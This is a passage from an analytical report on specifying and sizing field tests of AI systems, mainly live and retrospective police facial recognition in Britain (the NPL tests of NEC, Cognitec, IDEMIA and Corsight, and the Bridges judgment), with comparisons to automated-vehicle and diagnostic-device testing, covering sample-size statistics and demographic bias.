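The most worrying gap is that only the military definitions assume somebody will try to defeat the system. Part 1 of the biometric standard excludes people who deliberately subvert the system, and Part 6 excludes vulnerability testing. A police force could follow both parts and never learn whether wanted people, who have the most reason to avoid recognition, can do so by wearing a cap and a surgical mask.

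Whether to allow simulation is harder to decide. The Pentagon manual requires test strategies to include it for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", which is sensible because testers shouldn't have to wait for a pedestrian to run in front of a shuttle. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its makers thought of, and field tests are valuable largely because they reveal others. A specification can allow simulation for rare events, provided the tester reports those results separately from the field results.

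### Writing the specification

Specifying operational conditions starts with listing those that could affect the system's performance. *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance*, a 2021 ISO/IEC standard, groups them by whether they concern the capture device (its position, for example), the people it captures, or how those people interact with it. The standard is for staged tests, but the grouping works just as well in the field. A police force would need to add its operators and its watchlist. A hospital testing software that reads scans would add the make of scanner, the mix of patients and how many scans a doctor has to get through in an hour.

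The first list of conditions will be too long. Testers can shorten it using the reference condition, or baseline, that the same standard requires. They run the system at the baseline, change one condition at a time and drop those that make no visible difference. This method can miss two conditions that do harm only in combination, so testers should keep any condition that staff or the vendor's guidance describes as a problem, even if it makes no visible difference in the trial.

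Each remaining condition then needs a range, since two testers could reasonably interpret a term like "normal lighting" differently. The limits should come from measurements at the site, such as light readings and passenger counts over several weeks, because the buyer wants to know about the conditions the product will meet there. They should not come from the vendor's manual, which describes the conditions in which the product works well.

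Next the tester decides which conditions to sample and which to stage. Sampling means taking conditions as they occur, such as ordinary passers-by, that day's weather and the usual crowd. Staging means arranging an event, such as sending a person whose face is on the watchlist past the camera. Part 6 of the ISO/IEC standard allows both. It accepts data from the system's normal operation, extra data collected while the system runs in an "evaluation mode", and data from a separate set of test subjects.

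Rare conditions usually need extra sessions, and the tester then has to weight the results. If *w* is the share of real use in a given condition and *r* is the system's success rate in that condition, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all conditions. Suppose a camera finds 80% of watchlisted people in dry weather and 45% in the rain, when hoods are up, and that a fifth of passengers come through in the rain. The overall rate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 45 = 73%. A tester who ran equal numbers of people through in dry and wet weather and pooled the results would report 62.5%, and one who tested only in dry weather would report 80%.

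Before the first session, the tester freezes the system and records the software version, the threshold, the camera model and its settings, and the computer that runs the software. The computer matters because engineers often compress a model to fit smaller hardware, and under the Pentagon manual, testers should consider how this affects performance. The Department of Defense also requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain the model, including whether they retrain it during the test. If they do, the tester is measuring different systems in the early and late sessions.

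Finally, the specification lists what the test will leave out, so that readers don't apply the result to uses that nobody examined. The tester should write most of this list before the test, because a gap first reported after a poor session looks like an excuse. The tester adds unplanned gaps afterwards, such as a session lost to a power cut, and gives the reason for each.

### A worked example: a camera at a railway station

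Suppose a police force works under a law worded like Washington's and wants to put a live face matching camera in a railway station to look for wanted and missing people. The law requires testing "in operational conditions" but gives no further detail. The specification below and its figures are invented. A real force would take the figures from its own station.

The force begins by watching the concourse. Passengers come out through the ticket barriers in bursts as trains arrive, many of them looking at their phones. On clear winter mornings, low sun shines through the east windows straight into the lens. On wet days, people keep their hoods up until they are well inside. The officer who receives the alerts also answers questions about lost property. The vendor's brochure mentions none of these details, but several could matter more than the choice of software.

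The watchlist needs to be specified as carefully as the camera. The force's pictures of wanted people are mostly custody photographs, some of them years old, and its pictures of missing people are often family snapshots. If the force photographs test participants against a white wall on the morning of the test, the software will have an easier task than it would in real use. The participants' pictures should therefore match the real list in quality and age, and the simplest way to get them is to ask participants to bring old ones.

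Four conditions seem likely to matter most: light, crowding, the length of the watchlist and how far the officer is into a shift. With three levels of each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, too many to test. The Pentagon manual's glossary includes combinatorial testing, a family of methods for covering the interactions between inputs. A common version covers every pair of levels from different conditions, which takes nine well-chosen sessions here. One of them will have low sun with a packed concourse, another low sun with a tired officer. The nine sessions won't cover every combination of three conditions, so a fault that appears only with low sun, a packed concourse and a tired officer could be missed. The force can add that session if it thinks the combination is common.

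The force can't guarantee low sun on a given day, so it books more dates than it needs and assigns sessions as the weather allows. The specification fits on one page.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Search a watchlist for people leaving through the main ticket barriers, and alert an officer on the concourse |
| Place | Camera above barriers 4 to 9, at its permanent height and angle |
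| Light | Night lighting; ordinary daylight; low sun through the east windows |
| Crowd | 5 to 120 people a minute, in three bands |
| Watchlist | 500, 1,000 and 2,000 faces, in the usual mix of custody pictures and snapshots |
| Population | All passengers. Participants match them by age, sex, skin tone and height, and include wheelchair users |
| Participants' behaviour | Own clothes, own pace, phones allowed. Instruction: "walk to the taxi rank" |
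| Operators | Officers from the normal rota with standard training, who don't know when participants will pass |
| Workload | Full shifts, with all their usual duties |
| Evasion | Extra runs with caps, masks and lowered heads. Report separately |
| Sampled | Passengers, weather, crowds |
| Staged | Participants' walks, evasion runs, watchlist length |
| Frozen | Software version, threshold, camera model and settings, server |
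| Results | Share of participants found; false alerts among other passengers; alerts on which the officer acted correctly |
| Left out | Snow, football crowds, the north entrance, participants under 18 |
| Test again if | Any frozen item changes, the camera moves or the watchlist passes 2,000 |

Two entries would probably be disputed. The vendor may object to the evasion runs, since no face matching software can identify a face the camera hasn't captured. That is a fair reason to report them separately, but the force still needs the figure if it plans to tell the public that the camera will catch dangerous people. Senior officers may object to the entry on workload, because the system's results will look worse if the officer is busy with lost property. They could reasonably give the officer no other duties, as long as they keep to that after the test.

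### How specifications fail

The people in a test often differ from the public. Volunteers tend to be whoever is easy to recruit, and Essex Police used its own officers as subjects in its acceptance test. Officers are working-age adults, mostly fit, and they know where the camera is. Even in a well-balanced group, people who know about the camera may glance at it and give the software a clear view. EU law makes both problems harder to avoid. The European Commission's text defines informed consent as agreement given after learning about all the relevant aspects of the test, so a test that depends on consent leaves out people who would refuse and includes only people who know about the test. The station specification only partly addresses these problems, by recruiting participants who match the passengers and giving them an errand. It handles false alerts better, because these come from ordinary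 passengers rather than recruited participants.

Test staff can differ from ordinary staff just as much. A force that wants a trial to go well will be tempted to send its most capable operators, and the vendor may offer an engineer to "help with the settings". The weapons statute's phrase "typical military users" is a good model for a police specification. Ordinary officers may still perform unusually well if the test sends them a watchlisted person every ten minutes, because people who check images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. At a real station, a true match might come once a week. Long shifts with few participants are more realistic, but they make the test slower and more expensive.

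Tests also tend to end up being held in fair weather, even when nobody intends it, because participants cancel in heavy rain and organisers prefer to wait for a dry day. The specification should state that sessions go ahead in the rain, and it should define bad weather by its effect on the camera. For the station camera, the worst conditions may come on a sunny January morning. A one-week test will still miss most of the year, so a force that tests in June should list winter among the conditions it did not test.

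The last failure happens when the vendor updates the software after the test, so that the result describes a product the deployer no longer uses. This could easily happen to the Virginia State Police, whose vendor's algorithms update automatically. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the vendor did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. A vendor can therefore keep many updates outside this definition by planning for them well enough. The Pentagon manual is stricter. It requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for retesting a system in service, and it requires testers to make it possible to detect when incoming data has drifted from what the system handled before.

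A police force can't repeat nine sessions at a station every time the vendor releases a new version. If the law lets it keep the video from the test, it can run the recording through the old and new versions at the same threshold and compare the results. This is only a benchmark test and doesn't test the officers, but it takes an afternoon and will show whether the update has made the software worse at recognising people in that concourse. The force should decide beforehand how large a drop would require it to repeat the test at the station.

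## Deciding how large the test must be

The specification for the station camera lists nine sessions but not how many people must pass the camera. Without that number, a result of no false alerts means little. Essex Police recorded no false alerts in its acceptance test. If the officers made only 100 passes, a system that wrongly flagged one person in 50 would still have had a 13% chance of that result. With 60 passengers a minute coming through the station barriers, the same system would give more than one false alert a minute.

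### The rule of three

Suppose a tester watches *n* people pass who are not on the watchlist, and each has the same chance *p* of setting off a false alert. If the passes are independent, the chance of no false alerts at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants the largest *p* that could plausibly have produced a clean run, and by convention "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

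*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without an error. After 100 operations without a complication, for example, the true complication rate could still be 3%. The rule works well once *n* is above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when a colleague reports an operation with no complications. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

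The rule also gives the length of test needed. Mansfield estimated a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 for the Metropolitan Police's software. To show that a system's rate is below that, a tester needs 3 × 6,000 = 18,000 passes without a false alert. At 60 passengers a minute, 18,000 people would pass the station camera in five hours.

That test is short but hard to pass. A system twice as good as required, with one false alert per 12,000 people, would average 1.5 false alerts in 18,000 passes and would fail nearly four times in five. A longer test can support the same claim while allowing some errors. It needs about 28,500 passes if one false alert is allowed and about 37,800 if two are. The tester has to fix the length and the permitted number of errors in advance, because repeatedly extending a failing test gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

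A claim about one group needs its own 18,000 passes. If the group makes up 5% of passengers, the camera has to film about 360,000 people, which would take 100 hours at the station. The tester must also find out who in the crowd belongs to the group. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition* lists race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age and disability among the characteristics that independent tests should cover. Combining these quickly produces groups too small to test by filming a crowd. Likewise, a force that wants to claim a rate of 1 in 6,000 in low sun needs 18,000 passes in low sun.

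### Miles without a death

For automated vehicles, the errors that matter most are far rarer. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

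NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has since estimated a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). That raises the requirement to about 294 million miles, because the test must get longer as human driving gets safer. The benchmark includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and raise the required mileage further.

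These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would be expected to have one or two deaths over 294 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if it had some deaths but was 20% safer than human drivers. It would need about 11 billion miles, or about 12 billion at the 2026 rate, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it was safer. Companies now run much larger fleets than the one in the RAND example, but they build up most of their mileage after regulators have let them carry the public, which is too late for a test that is supposed to come before approval.

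Testers can get an answer sooner by counting more common events. At the human rates RAND used, 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash would be enough. But the comparison with human drivers is imperfect because they don't report every crash. One estimate RAND cited put the unreported share at 60%. If a company records every scrape while human drivers don't, its cars will look worse than they are. A good crash record is also weak evidence about deaths if the cars avoid minor collisions but occasionally make a very serious mistake.

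### Patients with the disease

A device that detects a disease will usually miss some cases, so the tester has to estimate its error rate and can't expect a test without errors. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device correctly identifies. Healthy patients don't count towards it, so even a very large trial can give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if few of its patients have the disease.

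If *s* is the expected sensitivity, the number of patients with the disease needed to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, is about

1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / 0.05².

For an expected sensitivity of 90%, this comes to 139 patients with the disease. The number rises to 246 for a sensitivity of 80% and to 385 for 50%, the worst case. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the hospital must enrol about 13,900 patients to find 139 cases. If one in 1,000 has it, the hospital must enrol about 139,000. Every enrolled patient needs a definitive diagnosis, including those the device has cleared, because otherwise nobody will find the cases it missed.

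A hospital could collect 139 known cases from its files in an afternoon, but these would all be patients whose disease a doctor has already found. They would probably include too few difficult cases, which would make the device look more sensitive than it is.

### Why repeated passes count for less

All these calculations assume independent trials, which face matching tests rarely have because sending one volunteer past the camera ten times is cheaper than hiring ten volunteers. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, 401 volunteers made about 4,000 passes. The laboratory also used a watchlist of 180,000 faces to produce more errors, then divided the false alert rate by 100 to estimate the rate for a list of 1,800. This allowed it to estimate a rate of 1 in 57,000 from about 4,000 passes. The division is reasonable if the rate is low and the shorter list contains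 a similar mix of faces, but the longer list adds comparisons without adding volunteers.

At a threshold of 55, three people caused all seven false alerts. The rates for each group imply that one woman caused five of them. Without her, the estimated false alert rate would have been about 1 in 200,000. The software scores some faces as similar to many others. When Mansfield searched for volunteers' photographs in a large set of custody pictures, one volunteer matched five strangers at scores above the default threshold, and Mansfield could not identify a reason.

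Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent passes that would give equally precise results. If each person makes *m* passes, and ρ is the correlation between passes by the same person, it is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, every pass counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, each person gets the same result every time, so 4,000 passes by 401 people give only as much information as 401 independent passes.

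The true figure for the Corsight test lies in between. The laboratory reported a detection rate of 89.3% with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, calculated from each volunteer's own average. A sample of about 1,200 independent passes (0.893 × 0.107 / 0.009²) would give the same standard error. The effective sample is therefore roughly 70% smaller than the apparent one, and ρ is about 0.27. The false alert figures give an effective sample of about 1,000, but this estimate is very rough because they come from only three people.

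A tester with money for more walks should therefore spend it on recruiting more volunteers. Doubling the number of volunteers would have raised the effective sample from about 1,200 to nearly 2,400, while doubling the number of walks per volunteer would have raised it only to about 1,300.

Observations of ordinary passengers aren't fully independent either. A hundred hours of filming at a commuter station will record many of the same people every morning, and one regular traveller who resembles somebody on the watchlist could cause a false alert each day. People filmed on the same day also pass the camera in similar light and crowds. All five days of filming for the British tests were bright and sunny, so the tests produced no data on performance in rain.

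### When wanted people are rare

Even accurate error rates can give officers a misleading idea of how many alerts will be wrong. Suppose a camera finds 89% of wanted people and gives one false alert per 6,000 others, as Mansfield estimated for the Metropolitan Police's software. If one person in 10,000 is wanted, a crowd of 60,000 contains six wanted people. The camera finds about five of them and gives about ten false alerts, so about two in three alerts are wrong. That proportion changes sharply with the share of wanted people in the crowd.

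| Wanted people | Number in a crowd of 60,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 53 | 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |

Essex Police's record looks much better than this, with four false alerts and about 350 positive ones, mainly because the force's false alert rate was only about 1 in 650,000 faces.

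Testers hire actors partly because wanted people are so rare. Estimating an 89% detection rate to within five points takes about 150 wanted people. If one passer-by in 10,000 is wanted, a police force would have to wait for 1.5 million people to pass the camera. But adding actors inflates the share of alerts that are correct. If 600 actors on the watchlist joined the crowd of 60,000, that share would rise to 98% without any improvement in the software. A test report should therefore give the detection rate and the false alert rate separately, so that the force can combine them with its own estimate of how many wanted people pass the camera.

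### What "no significant difference" means

A small test can fail to detect a real difference between groups. In the test of the Metropolitan Police's software, the system recognised Black women on 83% of their passes and the other groups on 90%. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.051. This was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so Mansfield classed the gap as not statistically significant and the system as equitable across gender and ethnicity. Computer Weekly reported the finding as "no statistical significance between demographic performance" at certain settings, which many readers would take to mean that the system worked equally well for every group.

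The data don't support that reading. Mansfield's figures give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly zero to 14 percentage points, which is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the results. At the upper end, the system would miss Black women more than twice as often as other people. With only 60 Black women, the study had about an even chance of finding a real gap of seven points statistically significant. It would have needed about 135 Black women to raise that chance to 80%.

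The Corsight results show the same problem with false alerts. At a threshold of 55 and with the long watchlist, Black volunteers set off false alerts on 0.54% of passes and white volunteers on none. The p-value was 0.24, and the National Physical Laboratory considered the software equitable at that setting, but acknowledged that there were too few alerts to reveal any variation. At a threshold of 40, with the same people and video, the rates were 6.98% and 0.30%, and the difference was highly significant. This makes it hard to assume equal treatment at 55, though it doesn't prove a disparity there, since the ratio between groups may change with the threshold.

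The small size of the watchlist supports the laboratory's verdict better than the p-value does. With a watchlist of 1,800, a rate of 0.54% falls to about 1 in 18,500, so few Black passers-by would face a false alert even if the disparity is real. This argument holds only while the force keeps its threshold high. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, no law or formal policy fixes the threshold, and the Metropolitan Police's Lindsey Chiswick suggested forces could lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack.

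Testers should report the number of people, passes and errors in each group, and a confidence interval for the difference between groups. If a group has no errors, they should also report an upper bound on its error rate. The 168 white volunteers made about 1,680 passes without a false alert. The upper bound on their rate is 0.18% if every pass counts and 1.8% if each person counts only once. Comparing 0.54% with zero ignores this uncertainty.

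The force should also decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept. It can then claim that the groups fare equally well only if the whole interval lies within that margin. Kalra and Paddock suggest a similar approach, a non-inferiority test, for showing that automated vehicles are at most slightly worse than human drivers. With a margin of five points, the result for Black women would have been inconclusive, and the force would have needed to recruit more Black women for the test.

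### What the laws require

Of the jurisdictions compared here, only California appears to fix the amount of testing in advance. Rules adopted in April 2026 require manufacturers to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is more than 30 times the human rate that RAND used. The requirement can exclude very poor systems, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

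Washington's law sets no sample size for testing face matching. An agency would need about 300 error-free trials to show that an error rate is below the 1% mark in the law's accountability reports. If it stopped after 20 error-free trials, it could rule out only rates above about 14%.

The number of trials a test needs depends on the error rate and on the smallest group that matters, so a fixed number would suit some systems badly. Legislators could instead specify what the test has to show, such as a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for every group that makes up at least 5% of passers-by. A tester could work out from this that each group needs at least 3,000 independent passes, or about 60,000 passers-by in all. An agency that ran a shorter test could not claim to have met the requirement.

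## Running a field test of face matching: the British police trials

No Act of Parliament requires British police to test face matching software in the field. The closest thing to a testing duty comes from *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), which Ed Bridges brought over South Wales Police's cameras. The Court of Appeal concluded that the equality duty requires a force to find out for itself whether its software is biased.

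### What the equality duty requires after Bridges

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used NEC's software on about 50 occasions and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice and was not on a watchlist. He lost the first hearing of his legal challenge in 2019. The lower court saw no firm evidence that this particular software was biased, and gave weight to the fact that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it.

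The Court of Appeal thought this put "the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that a public body does not overlook something it ought to know. A body that lacks the information it needs must therefore get it, and can't use the lack of evidence as a reason not to look. The body can't delegate the duty, which continues for as long as the policy does.

The officer's check did not satisfy the duty, because people also misidentify strangers and the check gave the force no information about bias in the software. One of the force's constables had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% involved people he classed as white north European. About three involved anyone else, which could be a low or high rate depending on how many other people had walked past. Nobody knew that number, because the system deleted the faces of people who didn't trigger an alert.

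An NEC manager said that the company trained its algorithm on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide mix of ethnic groups, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that this secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not release the force from its duty. They also held that the force was not excused because it was only running a trial, and thought that a trial was, if anything, when it most needed the information.

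A force must take reasonable steps and can check the software "either directly or by way of independent verification", but the judgment doesn't prescribe a method. The legal charity Public Law Project, in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision making*, reads the case as obliging public bodies to test for discrimination and not to rely on a manufacturer's broad assurances. That seems right in practice, since it is hard to see how else a force would find out about a bias, but a force could argue that a benchmark test is enough. The duty concerns how a force reaches its decision, not what it decides, so a force that tests its software, finds a bias and considers it seriously may not breach the duty by continuing to use the software. The Equality Act's separate ban on discrimination would still apply.

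### How the National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's system

In August 2021, a year after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police won a Home Office grant to test NEC's software for accuracy and fairness. The National Physical Laboratory got the contract at the end of that year, and its customers were the two forces already using the software. According to Mansfield, the Metropolitan Police supplied the software licence, a server, custody photographs and some of the volunteers. NEC wrote a program to run bulk searches of still photographs, following the laboratory's specification.

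The test covered three police uses. Live matching checks the faces of people walking past a camera against a watchlist. Retrospective matching searches a database for a face in an existing picture, such as a still from a security camera. In operator-initiated matching, an officer photographs somebody with a phone and searches for them on the spot.

The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, mostly through acting agencies. The youngest were police cadets. Staff took several photographs of each person, including one in the style of a custody picture, and then sent the volunteers into the crowds at four police deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. About 132,000 members of the public passed the cameras on those five days.

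Each volunteer walked past about ten times and had a badge scanned after every walk so the testers could later find the walk on the video. A round trip had to take at least a minute because the software ignores a second alert for the same person within 30 seconds. Volunteers didn't have to look at the camera, but the testers asked them not to look down at their phones, which real passers-by often do. The police left the volunteers off their live watchlist to avoid interrupting the operation.

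That autumn, the testers replayed the video against their own watchlist. It held the volunteers' custody-style pictures and about 178,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. To measure false alerts, they removed the volunteers' pictures from the list, so that any match with a volunteer had to be wrong. They ignored matches with the ordinary crowd because nobody could say which were correct. The list was about 20 times longer than any that police had used, so they scaled the false alert rates down to match lists of 10,000 and 1,000 faces.

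At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the system found 89% of volunteers. It gave a false alert for about one person in 6,000 with the longer of those lists, or one in 60,000 with the shorter. Earlier versions, used in the Metropolitan Police's trials between 2016 and 2019, found about 72% of the people they should have and wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000, with lists of only 2,000 to 4,000 faces.

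The 89% detection rate slightly overstates how well the system would work in live use. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33°C heat and the replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles, so the first results were poor. The testers loosened the face detection settings for that video and reran it. They then did the same for London, which raised the overall detection rate from 85% to 89% and the number of false alerts from ten to twelve. Engineers do tune a system to its site, but police using it live can't scan the same crowd again with new settings after finding out whom it missed.

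The table gives detection rates at 0.6 and the number of volunteers who set off at least one false alert against the full list of 178,000. The run at 0.56 used the stricter face detection settings for London, so it probably understates the increase.

| Group | Found at 0.6 | People with a false alert at 0.6 | People with a false alert at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 87% | 2 | 16 |
| Men | 90% | 5 | 17 |
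| Asian | 91% | 4 | 8 |
| Black | 86% | 3 | 22 |
| White | 89% | 0 | 3 |
| Under 21 | 84% | 0 | 7 |
| 21 to 30 | 87% | 7 | 18 |
| 31 to 42 | 91% | 0 | 7 |
| Over 42 | 93% | 0 | 1 |

Detection rates differed by a statistically significant amount only between age groups, and age may not be the cause. Most of the under-21s were cadets who came on the busiest day, when taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter people. On that day the system found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of those below that height. For a force trying to find missing children in a crowd, the position of the camera probably matters more than the algorithm.

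In the searches of still photographs, the software ranked the right person first every time. The pictures were easy to match because staff usually retook blurred ones and took them within a day or two of the reference photograph, so aging was not a factor. The perfect score also covers only people who were in the database. When Mansfield searched for volunteers who weren't, 17 of them scored at least 0.56 against a stranger, and 11 of them were Black. Science & Technology in Policing nevertheless reported "no demographic performance variation" for both uses, without mentioning these limits.

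### Why the results changed below 0.6

Software usually gives two strangers a low similarity score, but a few pairs of strangers score highly. In Mansfield's data, these pairs involved Black volunteers more often than others. At a threshold of 0.64, no volunteer scored high enough against a stranger to cause a false alert, so the test showed no difference between groups. At lower thresholds, the high-scoring pairs cause false alerts, and the group with the most of these pairs gets the most alerts. At 0.56, about one in five Black volunteers set off at least one false alert, compared with one in 57 white volunteers.

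The software is therefore no fairer above 0.6 than below it. It makes so few mistakes above 0.6 that the unevenness affects few people and a test of 400 volunteers can't detect it. Mansfield recommended using 0.6 or above where operationally possible, although the system then finds fewer of the people on the watchlist. With London's original settings, it found 94% of volunteers at 0.56, 85% at 0.6 and 79% at 0.64. On the busiest day in Oxford Street, when about 38,000 people passed, a watchlist of 10,000 would have produced about 25 false alerts at 0.56 and six at 0.6.

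### Cognitec, IDEMIA and Corsight

The laboratory gave the 2022 videos and photographs to the Metropolitan Police so that testers could reuse them. A later test used them to assess the software behind the Police National Database, which lets forces across the UK search about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, police run around 25,000 face searches a month on the database, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

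The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in a database of about 180,000 pictures. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of them. The testers also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, and the last four columns show how often these searches returned at least one wrong person.

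| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned: all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Searches for Black women had the highest error rate. At a threshold of 0.8, 9.9% of them returned a wrong person, compared with 0.4% of searches for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, so a real search at the same threshold would return wrong people more often. A wrong match could make a suspect of someone in the database who only resembles the person in the picture.

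The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the mix of wrong candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. Police can't remove that effect by buying better software, although better software was available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that the version tested dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since. The laboratory was right to test the 2020 version because police were using it.

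The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company IDEMIA for a new national matching service. In a separate *Summary* (2025), the department reported that the laboratory had found settings that combined high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. The summary doesn't give error rates or name the settings, so readers can't tell how many correct matches police would lose by using them.

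The National Physical Laboratory reported detection rates for Corsight's live system ranging from 94% at a threshold of 45 to 83% at 63. The system's overall rates at 55 look good, but the laboratory judged it not equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. At that setting, the laboratory expected a false alert for about one in 375 Black women and had recorded none for white volunteers. It judged the same threshold acceptable with a watchlist of 1,800. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* states that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, but gives the verdict only for 63 and 55.

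None of the laboratory's error rates comes from a system running live.

| Test | What the software processed | Live or stored |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, live matching | Street video from 2022 | Stored |
| NEC, retrospective and phone searches | Photographs taken by staff and volunteers | Stored |
| Cognitec | The same photographs | Stored |
| IDEMIA | A similar set of photographs | Stored |
| Corsight, laboratory test | The same street video | Stored |
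| Corsight, Cambridge study | Actors passing police cameras in Chelmsford | Live |

Reusing the data saves money and makes products easier to compare. But most of what British police know about the fairness of their software then comes from one group of about 400 people, filmed in good weather. If unusually few of those people happen to resemble strangers, every product tested on the group would look better than it should.

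### What police did about the Cognitec results

The Home Office published the Cognitec results in December 2025. It said that it had bought a new algorithm and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, and expected that work to begin before the end of March 2026. In the meantime it relied on human review, in which a trained user and then an investigator must look at every possible match. The Court of Appeal had already held that this kind of check does not satisfy the equality duty. But the police now had test results, which South Wales Police had lacked, so the legal question would be how seriously the police had considered those results.

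The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the database's threshold to reduce it. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

That is a large drop, but some leads point to the wrong person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 cut the share of searches returning a wrong person from 32.6% to 0.2%, while the share finding the right person fell only from 99.8% to 97.4%. Police would lose more correct matches than the laboratory test did, because a still from a shop camera scores lower against the right face than a sharp photograph does. To weigh the lost correct matches against the avoided wrong ones, somebody would have to run closed cases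 at both thresholds and count how many of the lost leads were correct. Neither the police nor the Home Office appears to have published such a count.

When the Home Office published the results, it didn't name the threshold in use, but said that at that setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups were large.

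The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

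### How the laboratory's rates compare with London's streets

The Metropolitan Police's annual report recorded ten false alerts among about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025. That is about one in 315,000, roughly a fiftieth of the laboratory's estimate of one in 6,000 for NEC's software.

The two figures are compatible if the force used a higher threshold than 0.6. At 0.64 the volunteers set off no false alerts in about 4,000 passes. Scaled to a list of 10,000, this shows only that the false alert rate is below about one in 24,000. The street figures suggest that the true rate is far lower. Like Essex Police's counts, they don't measure misses, so they can't confirm the 89% detection rate.

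Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten is a small number, but if 30% of passers-by had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk, a result at least this uneven would occur only about once in 600 times. The algorithm could be responsible. The watchlist could be too, because a false match usually involves two people of the same sex and ethnic group. A high threshold seems to have made false alerts rare, but not equally likely across ethnic groups. The best argument for accepting the risk is that it is tiny for a passer-by.

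### Objections to the trials

The police had considerable influence over what the laboratory measured. The NEC test left out officers' decisions and people trying to avoid the camera. It summarised performance at the vendor's default threshold. It also counted a system as fair if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer volunteers.

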